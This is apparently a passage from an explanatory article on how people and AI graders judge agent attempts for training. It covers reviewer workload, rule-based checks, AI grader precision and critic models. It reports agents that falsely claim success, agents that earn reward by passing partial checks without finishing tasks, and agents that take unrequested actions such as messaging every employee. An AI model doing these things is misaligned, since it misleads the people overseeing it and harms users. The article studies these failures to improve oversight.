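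Mercor's next offer arrived on a Sunday, with an introductory meeting at 6.30 that evening. The job was to judge how well a chatbot followed instructions in conversations and whether its tone was right. Katya was afraid that this work would vanish too, so she kept going until she had to sleep. One person's experience is weak evidence of how common this is, but insecure work gives people a reason to keep judging when they are exhausted.

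### Choosing which attempts people judge

Evaluation takes less labour if people judge only the attempts that would teach the reward model most. A common method is to train several copies of the model and pick attempts on which they disagree. Suppose three copies give one expense claim a 95%, 50% and 5% chance of approval, and all three give another claim 50%. The average is 50% for both claims, but a verdict on the first will show that at least one copy was badly wrong. The second may just be a borderline claim on which reviewers would differ.

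Selecting puzzling attempts for review saves less labour than one might hope, and Christiano and colleagues found that it did worse than random selection on some tasks. It also makes the verdicts unrepresentative. If reviewers see only puzzling attempts and reject 40% of them, the agent's overall failure rate may be 4%. Developers still need a random sample to measure how well the agent is doing. They should also shuffle the queue, since Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out that a fixed order can leave the same kinds of attempt to tired reviewers every time.

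### Letting a program check

A program that checks results costs almost nothing to run once somebody has written it. How well it agrees with experts depends on what it checks. In *AgentRewardBench*, experts judged 83.8% of the attempts that passed the rule-based checks to be successful, a share called *precision*. But only 55.9% of the real successes passed the checks. For example, an agent asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city might answer in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park, and this would fail because the rule accepts only the park's name.

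Newer checking programs can do much better. Those in *OpenComputer* read an application's stored data and files instead of matching text, and their verdicts agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for an AI judge. The comparison favours the programs, because Wei and colleagues kept only tasks whose results a program could inspect.

The reward for an attempt is the share of checks it passes, so an agent can earn a high reward without completing the task. GPT-5.4 earned an average of 88.4% but fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks. If one of seven checks is whether a manager approved the dinner, an agent that ignores this rule but passes the other six checks still earns 86%.

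### Letting another model judge

AI graders can cheaply judge work that no existing program can check. The best grader in *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 with tools for opening screenshots, cost about $0.40 per recording. At that price, 5,000 verdicts would cost about $2,000, compared with at least $240,000 for people in the example above. A two-hour log would cost more to process, however.

Accuracy has improved since *AgentRewardBench* tested 12 graders in 2025. None reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each one approved were failures. Some graders relied on the agent's own account of what had happened. In one task, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the grader repeated the claim.

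GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% on the harder recordings in *AgentHorizon* and 92.6% on the easier ones, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. Newer models may do better. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score on the harder recordings from 68.6% to 80.9%, but Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, did better when given the whole recording than when using tools.

Graders are most reliable when the criteria are factual. *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data over time, compared an AI grader with a person on 300 answers. The two agreed on 98.4% of labels for whether individual claims were faithful, but on only 76% of labels for quality. Written guidance for the grader also seems to help. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its grader notes on what each task required and reported agreement with human judgement at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. These values are a little high because ambiguous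 cases counted as agreement.

A high rate of agreement can also hide a serious weakness. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a grader agreed with people on 75 of 80 tasks, or 94%. People passed only 20 of the tasks, so a grader that failed everything would have agreed with them on 60. All five disagreements were over tasks that people had passed and the grader had failed. A quarter of the successes would therefore earn no reward, which matters when successes are rare.

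The opposite mistake can be worse for training. On the harder recordings, GPT-5.5 accepted 72% of the valid ones and wrongly accepted 10% of the others. The table applies those rates to 1,000 attempts by a fairly good agent and a poor one:

| | Agent succeeds 30% of the time | Agent succeeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Successes approved | 215 | 36 |
| Failures approved | 70 | 95 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 25% | 73% |

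With the poor agent, most approved behaviour would be failure. The figures are pessimistic for ordinary use, since every failure in *AgentHorizon* looks almost right and most real failures are easier to spot. But training reinforces behaviour that the grader wrongly approves, so near misses should become more common as training goes on.

People can limit the damage by reviewing only the attempts that the grader approves. For the better agent, this means 285 reviews instead of 1,000. It removes the false approvals that reviewers can recognise, but loses the 85 successes that the grader rejected. Reviewing a small random sample of the rejected attempts would show whether that loss is growing.

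### Critiques that help people judge

A model can also point out possible faults and leave the verdict to a person. If the model reports that the logo contains a pentagon instead of a triangle, the reviewer can confirm this in seconds without searching 115 steps for a mistake that may not exist.

OpenAI tested a critic model for code, CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The model found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People who worked with it found about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. When GPT-5 reported faults on Cao and colleagues' airline and shop tests for agents, people also confirmed most of the faults they checked.

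A critique that misses the important fault is less helpful, because a reviewer who trusts it may stop looking. The graders in *AgentHorizon* were particularly poor at explaining harmful side effects, such as a message to every employee that the user hadn't asked for. GPT-5.5 rejected the recording and named the right kind of fault in only 24% of these cases, compared with 78% when the main goal had failed. Lù and colleagues found that other graders did even worse on side effects. Reviewers could use critiques to find errors in the requested work, but they would still need to search the log themselves for actions nobody requested.

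### Work that no program can check

These savings are greatest where success is a matter of fact. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own first tests, leading agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, but expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

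The supply of verdicts may be part of the reason. A program can grade millions of attempts at a coding problem, while a research paper can take an expert hours to judge, and experts may disagree. Kapoor and colleagues don't test this explanation, and open-ended work may also be harder for other reasons. But if too few verdicts are holding back open-ended work, faster checks will widen the gap unless developers use the time they save on work that still needs an expert to judge it.
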